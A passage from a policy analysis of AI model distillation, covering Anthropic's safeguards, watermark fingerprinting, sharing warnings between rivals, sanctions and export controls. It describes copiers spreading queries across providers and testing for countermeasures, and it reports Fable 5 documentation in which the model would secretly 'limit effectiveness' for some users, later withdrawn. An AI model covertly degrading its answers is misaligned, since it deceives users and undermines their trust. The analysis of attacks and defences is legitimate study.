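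Many legitimate programs change earlier parts of a conversation, for instance by summarising old messages to save space. Their developers have to either adjust them or let the API drop the affected reasoning, in which case Claude may need many more tokens to continue. Anthropic reduced the disruption by starting with accounts created since August 31, where it saw the most abuse. It then applied the check to all API accounts on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

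The claimed reduction of 90 to 99% probably refers only to reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same as a reduction of 90 to 99%. If the two figures are the same measurement, the safeguards may have done little to reduce the collection of ordinary answers.

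Anthropic's range, from a 90% cut to a 99% cut, is also very wide. A 90% cut to the estimated 288 billion tokens that Alibaba collected would leave 29 billion, and a 99% cut would leave about 3 billion. DeepSeek used about 8 billion tokens, estimated the same way, to improve its six small student models. After a 90% cut, a copier on Alibaba's scale could therefore still collect more than three times as much text as DeepSeek used, though the text would be less valuable without the teacher's full reasoning.

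Anthropic calls its evidence "early", and the company can count only the copying it detects. If some copiers had moved to a route that Anthropic doesn't monitor, its figures would show the same improvement as if those copiers had stopped. Others may have switched to OpenAI's or Google's models. Reuters later reported that safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which provides some independent support, although the report relied on one anonymous source.

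Anthropic also says the safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1%, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. It isn't clear from the report what the 0.1% is a share of. If it is a share of accounts, the third row of the table applies. If it is a share of requests, then at a rate of 0.1% a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, assuming the mistakes are independent, and a business that sends a million should expect about 1,000. In practice, the mistakes probably fall repeatedly on a few customers whose ordinary work resembles copying, and most customers would never notice a problem.

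### Altering answers to suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful as training data. Copiers would know to try another route if they got an error message, but they may waste months training on slightly worse answers.

If a developer deliberately degrades its answers to suspected accounts, a wrongly suspected customer is much worse off than if the developer had refused to answer. In the example with a 0.1% error rate, nearly 10,000 honest accounts would get degraded answers. A programmer at a hospital might install faulty code, or a researcher might publish a result based on a bad analysis. Neither would know there was anything to appeal, and the developer would still be charging them for the answers.

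Copiers are also more likely than honest customers to notice subtly altered answers. According to the same advisory, the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A company that buys millions of answers for training has good reason to test them, whereas most customers pay for Claude because they can't easily check or do the work themselves. Subtle alteration could therefore fail against the best-organised copiers and still harm customers mistaken for copiers.

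Anthropic has already had to retreat from a similar practice. According to Willison, the documentation for Fable 5, released in June 2026, said the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the secrecy upset AI researchers. Anthropic apologised within days and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

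Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) quotes, is the best case for hidden safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic still concluded that users should know which safeguards apply to them and why.

The episode is only an approximate test of the agencies' recommendation. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the safeguard as aimed at suspected distillation, but Anthropic's wording covered frontier model development more broadly. The safeguard could have affected a researcher who asked Fable for help designing a training run but copied none of its answers. Still, the agencies published their recommendation three months after Anthropic apologised for hiding this sort of change from its users.

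Visible measures seem better than secretly altered answers for most suspected accounts. A developer can ask for proof of identity, slow the account down or send its requests to a weaker model, and an honest customer can then complain. Secretly altering answers would be easier to justify where the developer has already linked the accounts to a particular copier by other means, but it could then usually close the accounts instead.

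### Fingerprints in the student model

A fingerprint may help to prove copying later, but doesn't stop it. The developer uses a secret key to slightly change which words its model chooses, and a student model trained on enough of the text picks up the same slight preference. People often call the mark in the text a watermark and the trace in the student a fingerprint.

Without a planted mark, it is very hard to show what a model was trained on. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) report in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that most methods for detecting whether a particular text was in a language model's pretraining data do little better than chance. A model can also fail to repeat text it was trained on, or produce a passage that was not in its training data.

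Xu and colleagues build on a method that divides the teacher's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. The key and the two preceding tokens decide which half of the vocabulary is green, so the list keeps changing and looks random to anyone without the key. The older version of the method gives every green word the same push. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the unknown student, which they call a proxy, to estimate which words would teach the preference best. The push for word t is:

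Δₜ = qₜ × (gₜ − L)

Here qₜ is the proxy's probability for the word, gₜ is 1 if the word is green and 0 if it is red, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green words. The formula measures how fast L would rise if training raised the proxy's score for that word.

In the earlier cat example, suppose the teacher and the proxy both give "sofa" a probability of 0.7, "roof" 0.2 and "keyboard" 0.1, and that the key makes "roof" and "keyboard" green. L is 0.3, and the push is −0.21 for "sofa", +0.14 for "roof" and +0.07 for "keyboard". "Roof" gets twice the push of "keyboard" because the proxy gives it twice the probability, and a student is more likely to learn a preference for a plausible word. If the developer adds these numbers to the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities, the teacher chooses "sofa" 63% of the time, "roof" 25% and "keyboard" 12%. Every sentence still makes sense,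 but over millions of words the green ones appear more often than they would without the push.

To test a suspected student, the developer gives it n passages and measures how much probability it puts on green words as the next word. A model that never learned from the marked text should average γ, the green share of the vocabulary, which is one half in these experiments. If the measured average is g, then the chance of a result at least that high from an innocent model is no more than:

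p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose a student averages 52% green. With 1,000 passages, p is 0.45, which is worthless as evidence, but with 10,000 it is about 0.0003, or one in 3,000. The test is therefore much easier to run on an open-weight model, where the developer can read the probabilities directly. On a closed model, the developer can only sample words, so it needs more queries for an equally reliable result.

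In the main experiment, a teacher with 7 billion weights solved 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, and students with 3 billion weights trained on its marked solutions. At the same teacher accuracy, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older one 0.09. The new method also worked when the student had a different design from the proxy, which matters because a developer rarely knows what model a copier is training.

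A mark that is too strong makes the answers worse. At one of the stronger settings, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, probably too few for paying customers. Xu and colleagues expect developers to mark only the answers they give to suspected copiers. But then the student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the trace weakens as the marked share falls. In a model the size of Kimi K3, whose developer has many other sources of data, the trace could be too faint to find.

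### Fingerprints as evidence

A strong fingerprint would give a developer important evidence in a lawsuit, because its logs can't show that anyone trained a model on the answers. If a student model uses the "green" words selected by a secret key unusually often, it has almost certainly learned from text marked with that key.

The fingerprint would not show how the text reached the student. The company could have trained on a public dataset (case 5) or on another open model that had been trained on Claude's outputs. A developer could narrow this down by using a different key for each group of suspected accounts. If the student matched only the key used for accounts traced to Alibaba, and the marked answers had never been published, the match would be strong evidence against Alibaba. It still would not show how much the copied answers had improved the student, so it would do little to prove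 damages.

A p-value of 0.01 is also weaker evidence than it seems if the developer runs many tests. A developer that tested 100 models that were not trained on its outputs should expect up to one false match at that level. The same problem arises if it tests one model against many keys and reports only the best result. The developer should therefore deposit the key with a third party before the test, choose the test passages in advance and require a p-value far below 0.01.

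American federal judges decide whether to admit an expert's method by considering factors including testing, peer review, error rate and acceptance among specialists. Fingerprinting does fairly well on the first three, since its error rate comes from a formula and Xu and colleagues published their work at a leading machine-learning conference, but acceptance will take longer. The accused company's experts would also need to see the key, and the court would have to keep it confidential because anyone who knew it could look for the mark.

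A fingerprint might be more useful for government sanctions than in court, because sanctions don't require proof to the standard of a trial. It would also be much better public evidence than an unexplained statement from an official. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned "watermarks" in July 2026, but the word could mean a planted mark or, more loosely, telltale behaviour such as a model calling itself Claude, and outsiders can calculate an error rate only for a planted mark.

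### Sharing warnings between rivals

Each developer sees only part of a copying campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud companies and API resellers compare what they see. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

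Sharing can help or harm honest customers, depending on how developers use the shared information. Suppose two developers serve the same customers, each with the 10 million accounts in the earlier example, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest customers. If they act only when both have flagged a customer, and their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly act against about 10 honest customers and catch 81% of the copiers. If each accepts the other's list without checking, almost 20,000 honest customers will lose access to both services. The benefit of waiting for agreement would be smaller in practice, because an unusual customer looks unusual to both developers and their mistakes are therefore not independent.

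The White House has promised to support such cooperation. The April 23 memo from Michael Kratsios, known as NSTM-4, made four commitments, which Khawam sets out in Just Security:

- to tell US AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and who is involved
- to help companies coordinate better with one another against them
- to develop best practices with industry for identifying and stopping large-scale distillation
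- to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable

The September advisory partly fulfils two of these commitments by naming companies, describing their tactics and recommending defences. Accountability mostly means sanctions. Coordination between companies is harder for the White House to deliver because antitrust law impedes it.

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Khawam thinks courts would probably allow narrow exchanges of security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. But lawyers would have to examine each type of exchange, which is slow when copiers change their methods within days. Bloomberg reported in April that companies were sharing little about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum because they weren't sure what the existing guidance allowed.

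Their caution is reasonable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply many of the best closed models, and an agreement between them to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott, especially if that customer is building a rival model. The companies' terms of use add to this risk, because some of those terms forbid far more than distillation. An exchange of warnings about false accounts could turn into an agreement about who may compete.

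Khawam proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from antitrust liability if they stay within set limits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would first issue a joint statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, in which they said antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Congress would then put the protection into law, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. The law matters because a policy statement only describes what the agencies intend to do. A later administration can withdraw it, and customers and competitors can still sue. Khawam's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, had asked the two agencies for guidance before the article appeared.

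A safe harbour would be easier to defend if it covered facts about fraud, such as network addresses and signs of linked accounts, and left each company to decide for itself whom to serve. It should also exclude prices, product plans and ordinary customers' data. With those limits, it would help against case 3 and give the companies little opportunity to exclude a competitor that pays openly.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on April 22, would create a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report attacks to the government, and would require the government to publish best practices. But the bill doesn't address information sharing between rival developers, and Khawam suggested adding a safe harbour for this to the bill or to a renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

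Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, and said the effort had taken on new significance in the debate over AI safety. An exemption written for AI safety in general could cover much more than distillation, including agreements to delay a release, so its exact wording would matter more than whether the bill included it.

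Another bill, from October 2026, would have NIST, the US standards agency, produce guidance. The guidance would be most useful to smaller developers, which can't afford a security team like Anthropic's. In a lawsuit, a developer that followed it could more easily show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, while one that ignored it would have more trouble defending against a negligence claim over stolen weights. Like the AI LEAD Act, these bills will lapse if they haven't passed by early January 2027.

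## Sanctions, trade restrictions and new legal rights

An American developer can close a copier's accounts, but only a government can cut the copier off from chips, banks and foreign customers. The US government already has most of the legal powers it would need to do this. It has used few of them against copying because using them imposes costs on American companies and risks retaliation from China. These powers also have little effect on a model whose weights are already public.

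### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill on copying is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on April 15. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

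- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number of queries, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

Using false accounts (case 3) meets the first two conditions. A developer that pays under its own name but breaks the terms (case 4) meets the third. The definition doesn't cover someone who downloads a public dataset (case 5), because they send no queries. Read literally, it also doesn't cover an intruder who steals the weights (case 1), although the bill's opening statement lists weights among the things Congress wants to protect.

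Only foreign companies and people can be "entities of concern", and the copied model must have an American owner. xAI, which Musk said had trained partly on OpenAI's models, could therefore keep doing so with no risk under the bill. A French start-up that did the same could face sanctions, because the definition includes any foreign party that carries out an extraction attack.

The State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign parties had carried out attacks and which resellers had supplied them with accounts. It would publish the attackers' names in an online "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. A committee of several departments would vote on whether to add attackers and resellers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The President could also block their property.

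The required vote applies only to attacks after the first assessment is finished, so the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 wouldn't trigger it. The assessment is due after 180 days and the vote after 210, which could leave the committee with only 30 days of new attacks to consider. The optional power to block property does cover the earlier campaigns.

The bill would punish copying after it happens but wouldn't stop anyone from querying a model. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates its effect in saying it would close a loophole in the chip controls. Khawam, in Just Security, makes the better case that the bill would require an unclassified report to Congress, updated yearly, on who copied and how, whereas Entity List and sanctions decisions usually rest on evidence the government never discloses. Khawam also sees an advantage in making the sanctions optional,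 because the President could offer to postpone them if a company stops copying.

### The objection about private terms

Under the bill's third condition, who may face federal sanctions depends on the terms of a private contract. In July 2026, Sun Media, a Taiwanese news service, quoted unnamed critics who object that terms of service vary between companies and can change often. They want the definition to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation, because the list might otherwise depend on what AI companies disclose.

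This objection is strong because a developer could add a ban on training to its terms and expose a customer in Seoul to American sanctions for work that was permitted a week earlier. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce some of these bans even between the developer and its customer, so the US government could end up sanctioning a company for breaching a term that the developer could not enforce in court.

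The bill requires the government to publish the name of any attacker it identifies, so officials have less choice about listing a company than about sanctioning it. Supporters can reply that officials would be unlikely to sanction a small start-up over a breach of terms. But a listed company could lose customers and investors even without sanctions, and the bill gives it no procedure to contest the accusation.

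The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed adding the text to what appears to have been the House's annual defence bill. That version put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the list. In November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill, to give the United States more time to make its own models safe.

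The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on December 8. Huizenga had proposed a separate division for the model theft act, but none of the bill's nine divisions has that title. Negotiators may have put parts of the act elsewhere, for instance in the last division, "Other Matters". The bill still needed final votes in both chambers.

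### What an Entity List designation would stop

Even without H.R. 8283, export-control law lets Commerce add a foreign party to the Entity List if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to. Large-scale copying of AI models might meet that standard, whether or not it is theft.

Once a company is on the list, suppliers need a licence to send it American chips, software and other goods covered by export rules, and licences are hard to get. The list restricts only what people send to the company, so an American can still download Kimi K3, use Moonshot's API or pay Moonshot for a licence. A listing alone wouldn't clearly prohibit Anthropic from answering the company's questions, since that depends on whether an answer counts as an export.

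The Z.AI case shows that a listing may achieve little against a company that gives its weights away. Commerce added Z.AI to the Entity List in January 2025. US agencies say the company went on to distil American models on a large scale, and in June 2026 it released the weights of GLM-5.2. The listing may have slowed Z.AI by limiting its access to American chips, but it didn't stop the company from releasing its weights or, if the agencies are right, from copying American models.

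The threat of being listed could deter other companies if they believed it. Suppose copying is worth $50 million to a developer, and being listed would cost it $200 million. The threat deters the developer only if it thinks copying raises its chance of being listed by more than 25 percentage points. The threat doesn't deter Z.AI, which is already on the list, and it does little to deter a company that expects to be listed for other reasons.

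DeepSeek may be such a company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025. The administration had held off because it didn't want to raise tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, a more serious charge than breaking Anthropic's terms.

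H.R. 8283 requires only a committee vote, and the episode suggests that such a vote might have no effect. The committee had already voted on DeepSeek, and the administration chose not to act. Congress could make listing automatic, but the President would then lose the bargaining power that Khawam values.

A listing would impose some costs on Americans. Chip and software suppliers would lose sales. Khawam expects cloud companies, API resellers and sites that host models to face a meaningful burden in checking whether their customers are listed companies or affiliates of listed companies.

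### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions are much harsher than the Entity List. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the company. Anyone who deliberately violates the sanctions can face up to 20 years in prison. According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened on July 21, 2026, to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft".

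The Treasury might be able to sanction distillers under a 2015 executive order, without a new law or a new declaration of national emergency. The order lets it block the property of foreigners responsible for cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets or economic resources, if the theft poses a significant threat to the United States. The Treasury would still have to explain what a distiller had stolen. It could point to computing time obtained under false names, which is also the best candidate for the property that a wire-fraud charge requires.

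The effect of sanctions would depend on the company. Alibaba has shares traded in New York and a large foreign cloud business, so sanctions would hurt it badly, along with its American shareholders. A start-up such as Moonshot has far fewer assets for the Treasury to freeze, though it would lose its API revenue from American users. Khawam proposes starting with the Entity List, then building up to a special sanctions programme with intermediate penalties, with full blocking as a last resort. The government would also need to give American companies time to end their dealings with sanctioned companies, and issue general licences for any dealings it wanted to allow.

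### The exception for information

IEEPA has an exception that matters a great deal for open models. Since 1988, Congress has barred the President from using the Act to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. In 1994 it extended the exception to every format. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked an attempt to ban downloads of TikTok, partly because the videos on TikTok are informational materials.

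No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights. A file of numbers that anyone can download closely resembles the data on a CD-ROM, which the statute expressly includes. The government could answer that a model is more like a machine tool than a book, because people use it to do things.

The Treasury's standard regulations would limit the exception to material that is complete when the transaction takes place. The exception might therefore protect someone who downloads K3's weights, which are a finished file, but probably not someone who pays Moonshot for API access, because K3 hasn't yet generated the answers they are buying.

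Another dispute raises doubts about whether the Treasury can block open weights at all. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide the origin of cryptocurrency payments. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that some of those programs were not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own, control or change them. Moonshot can't withdraw K3's weights either, but it claims rights over them through its licence, so a court might treat the weights differently from the programs.

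Under that licence, a company that offers K3 as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, no large American host could lawfully sign one. Smaller hosts would need no agreement, so they might be able to continue. Sanctions could therefore shift K3 from the large cloud companies, which are best able to check customers and filter requests, to small ones.

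### Sanctions for trade-secret theft

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, specifically targets trade secret theft. Each year, the President must report to Congress on foreign individuals and companies that have knowingly carried out or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. The government must then impose at least five penalties from a list on each company named, unless the President grants a waiver. The penalties include freezing the company's assets, adding it to the Entity List and banning American banks from lending to it.

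The State Department first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor. That case resembles the theft of model weights (case 1). The Act fits most distillation poorly because a model's ordinary answers probably aren't trade secrets, though hidden reasoning traces (case 2) are a better basis for applying it.

Officials might stretch the term "trade secret" anyway, because courts usually defer to the government on sanctions. Sokhansanj warns that this broader definition could then spread to private lawsuits. Judges would not have to follow it, but an American start-up accused of distillation would have to argue against a definition that the US government had adopted. The Act's reference to people who "benefited" could also worry companies that build on a copied model, though it would apply to them only if they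 knew about the theft.

### Chips in overseas data centres

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for much of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the Business Times, it targets large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Earlier controls mainly governed where the chips went, so a developer in Beijing could rent Nvidia processors in Malaysia without importing any. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand in this way.

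The rule applies whether or not a company has copied anything, so Commerce doesn't have to trace queries to prove copying. But it also gives developers no incentive to stop distilling, because they would still be restricted if they did. It might even make copying more attractive, since generating text with Claude uses Anthropic's processors instead of the developers' own.

The rule will probably delay large models much more than small student models. Data-centre companies in Asia bear part of the cost and have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 soon afterwards, although other factors may have contributed.

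### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export controls for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. Anthropic hadn't been sending anyone the models' weights; foreign customers sent questions to its servers and received text. The order raises the question of whether export controls cover this kind of remote use, and the answer could affect every closed model.

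Export law clearly lets the Commerce Department control exports of a model's weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Some answers could be controlled too, because technical information needed to make a restricted weapon is controlled whoever writes it, but answers about subjects such as tax law or web design are not. In opinions going back to 2009, Commerce had said that letting foreigners use computing power on a company's servers was not in itself an export.

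If Commerce now treats access to a frontier model as an export, it has a strong legal tool against copying. A Beijing developer that used a false account to query Claude would be evading export controls, a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that Claude's answers were secret or anyone's property.

The same reading would expose Anthropic to civil penalties, because Commerce can impose them for unlicensed exports without proving that the exporter knew what it was doing. If each exchange that Anthropic attributes to Chinese copiers was an export, Anthropic would have made about 45 million illegal exports because it was deceived. Commerce would be unlikely to punish it, but Anthropic would have good reason to stop reporting copying campaigns in public.

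Honest foreign customers would also suffer. A German hospital or an Indian bank that builds its software on Claude needs to know that the service will remain available, and the June order showed that it might not. Some would presumably move to open models, including Chinese ones.

Congress could settle the matter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled items over a network. The vote suggests many members thought the existing law was unclear. A law that covered only the most dangerous models and exempted developers who had been deceived would avoid most of these problems.

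### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

Governments can also restrict who uses a copied model. The narrowest limits apply only to governments' own systems. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the defence authorisation for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company. Agencies and contractors pay to find and replace the software.

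These bans make sense for reasons that have little to do with copying. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. That would be a good reason to keep R1 out of military software even if DeepSeek had never queried OpenAI's models.

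A wider option is to restrict American companies that host Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to the Commerce Department's power over foreign information technology. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help Russia's intelligence services. In January 2025 it used the same power to restrict a whole category of products, Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It could likewise restrict particular AI developers or set technical standards for models.

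This power comes from IEEPA, so the exception for information applies here too. A ban on hosting K3 for paying customers looks easier to defend than a ban on downloading it, since hosting is a service. The government would probably need a new law from Congress to ban downloads, as it did with TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. However, that law targeted a Chinese owner's control of an app and its users' data, whereas Moonshot gets no data from someone who runs K3 on an isolated computer.

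A general ban would also be very hard to enforce. The weights are already on many computers, and a company could fine-tune a Chinese model and give it a new name. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes a rushed ban for these reasons and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies. It proposes that the government first test models regularly, at an estimated cost to CAISI of about $60 million a year. Cloud companies and federal buyers could then adopt the resulting standards, and restrictions could follow for models that failed.

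American companies that already use Chinese models would bear most of the burden of a ban. A firm such as Airbnb would have to choose another model, fine-tune it again and repeat its tests. A start-up might have to pay more for a closed model or accept a weaker open one. The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee seems to account for this, because its recommendations start with building an American alternative, which would help those firms switch.

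### A new right in model outputs

Congress could fill most of the gaps in private law by giving developers an exclusive right in their models' outputs. The right might last two years and forbid anyone to train a competing model on the outputs without permission. It wouldn't require a human author, as copyright does, and unlike a contract it would bind people who never agreed to it. A developer could therefore sue someone who trained on a public dataset of outputs (case 5) as well as a customer who broke the terms.

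The argument for a new legal right is that copiers free-ride on the developer's investment, and legislatures have acted on similar arguments before. In 1984 Congress created a ten-year right in the layouts of computer chips, which copyright and patents covered poorly, but expressly allowed reverse engineering. In 1996 the EU created a 15-year right for people who invest substantially in a database.

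The EU's experience with its database right suggests that a new legal right won't necessarily bring new investment. In 2005 the European Commission reviewed the right and found no proof that it had increased the production of databases. American companies, which had no such right, remained ahead. The comparison isn't exact, because training a frontier model costs far more than compiling most databases.

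Sokhansanj opposes anything like a property right in outputs, because it would let AI companies control later uses of text they did not write. Sokhansanj wants policy to focus on disguised access, and wants the government to take stronger measures only if it first finds that distillation matters enough to justify them. CAISI could test whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, whether existing open models already provide the same uplift, and which kinds of access matter most.

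The web is now full of AI-written text, so any developer that trains on web pages also trains on its rivals' outputs, usually without knowing which sentences they are. Under a strict right, OpenAI could sue Anthropic, Anthropic could sue Google, and a university could be liable to all three. If Congress exempted text that people had posted online, developers could again do nothing about case 5.

The right would also be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, for the same reasons that a contract claim is. American start-ups and researchers would have to obey it, so it would restrict competition in the United States much more than it would restrict the campaigns that prompted the proposal.

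### Sanctioning the fraud

Fedasiuk proposes a narrower rule that would sanction Chinese developers for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation can't be enforced, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that the US government already has the legal powers to punish the fraud. Under this rule, a developer that opened thousands of accounts under false names would face sanctions, while one that paid for access under its own name would face at most a lawsuit for breach of contract.

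Congress could bring H.R. 8283 close to this proposal by deleting the third condition and removing the word "contractual" from the first. The bill's treatment of resellers would also fit well. It covers foreign companies that knowingly supply accounts to get around location restrictions, but protects services that merely disguise a user's location so that people in China can use the internet freely.

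This rule would rely on the strongest evidence, which is about who sent the requests. The government could check Anthropic's account records without working out how much Claude's answers improved anyone's model. The rule would also be easier to defend abroad, because American companies that distil each other's models would have to meet the same standard of honesty, at least if prosecutors enforced fraud law in the United States.

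Sanctions for fraud would still depend a good deal on the developers' own policies. An account is often false only because Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies, a policy it could change at any time. The sanctions would also do nothing about a company that got the same abilities honestly and released them without safeguards. Fedasiuk accepts that ending the copying campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

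### How China could respond

On April 24, soon after the White House memo on distillation, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Khawam.

Beijing rejects the accusations and can retaliate strongly. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electric motors, chips and weapons. The two governments had other disputes at the time, but they suspended both measures for a year under the same truce. H.R. 8283 applies a similar ownership test to copiers' affiliates. The risk of retaliation may help explain the administration's reluctance to list DeepSeek.

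China also has a 2021 law against foreign sanctions, which lets the government freeze the assets of people who help impose sanctions on China and lets Chinese companies sue those who carry them out. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot, a bank or cloud company with business in both countries could break American law by serving it and Chinese law by refusing.

The Chinese government could also stop its developers from releasing the weights of their best models. That would hurt the American start-ups that depend on those models, but it would reduce the danger from open-weight copies more than any measure available to the US government.

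### Options and harms

The table shows what each measure could do about future copying and releases. None of them removes a model that people have already downloaded.

| Option | Developers' lost sales | Dangerous open-weight copies | Chinese military use | Who else bears the cost | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list under H.R. 8283 | Small deterrent | Small deterrent | None | Companies listed by mistake | Not law |
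| Entity List | Slows rivals that need American chips | May delay the next model | May delay the next model | American suppliers and cloud companies | Z.AI listed, DeepSeek approved but not listed |
| Blocking sanctions | Strong against companies with foreign business | Deters some companies, weak once weights are public | Little | Investors, hosts and users of Chinese models | Threatened |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Strong if real secrets were taken | Same as blocking | Little | Same as blocking | In force, poor fit for ordinary answers |
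| Rule on overseas computing | Slows rivals whether or not they copy | Delays large models | Delays large models, not small ones | Asian data centres | In force since November 19 |
| Licences for foreign queries | Reduces copying but also foreign sales | May delay the next model | May delay the next model | Honest foreign customers | June order lifted, legal question open |
| Procurement bans | Small gain | Protect government systems only | None | Agencies and contractors | Partly in force |
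| General ban on Chinese models | Wins back some American customers | Little, since attackers ignore it | None | American firms built on them | Not adopted |
| New right in outputs | Strong at home, weak in China | Little | None | Start-ups and researchers | Proposal only |
| Sanctions for fraud only | Deters disguised copying | May delay the next model | May delay the next model | Few honest users | Possible under existing law |
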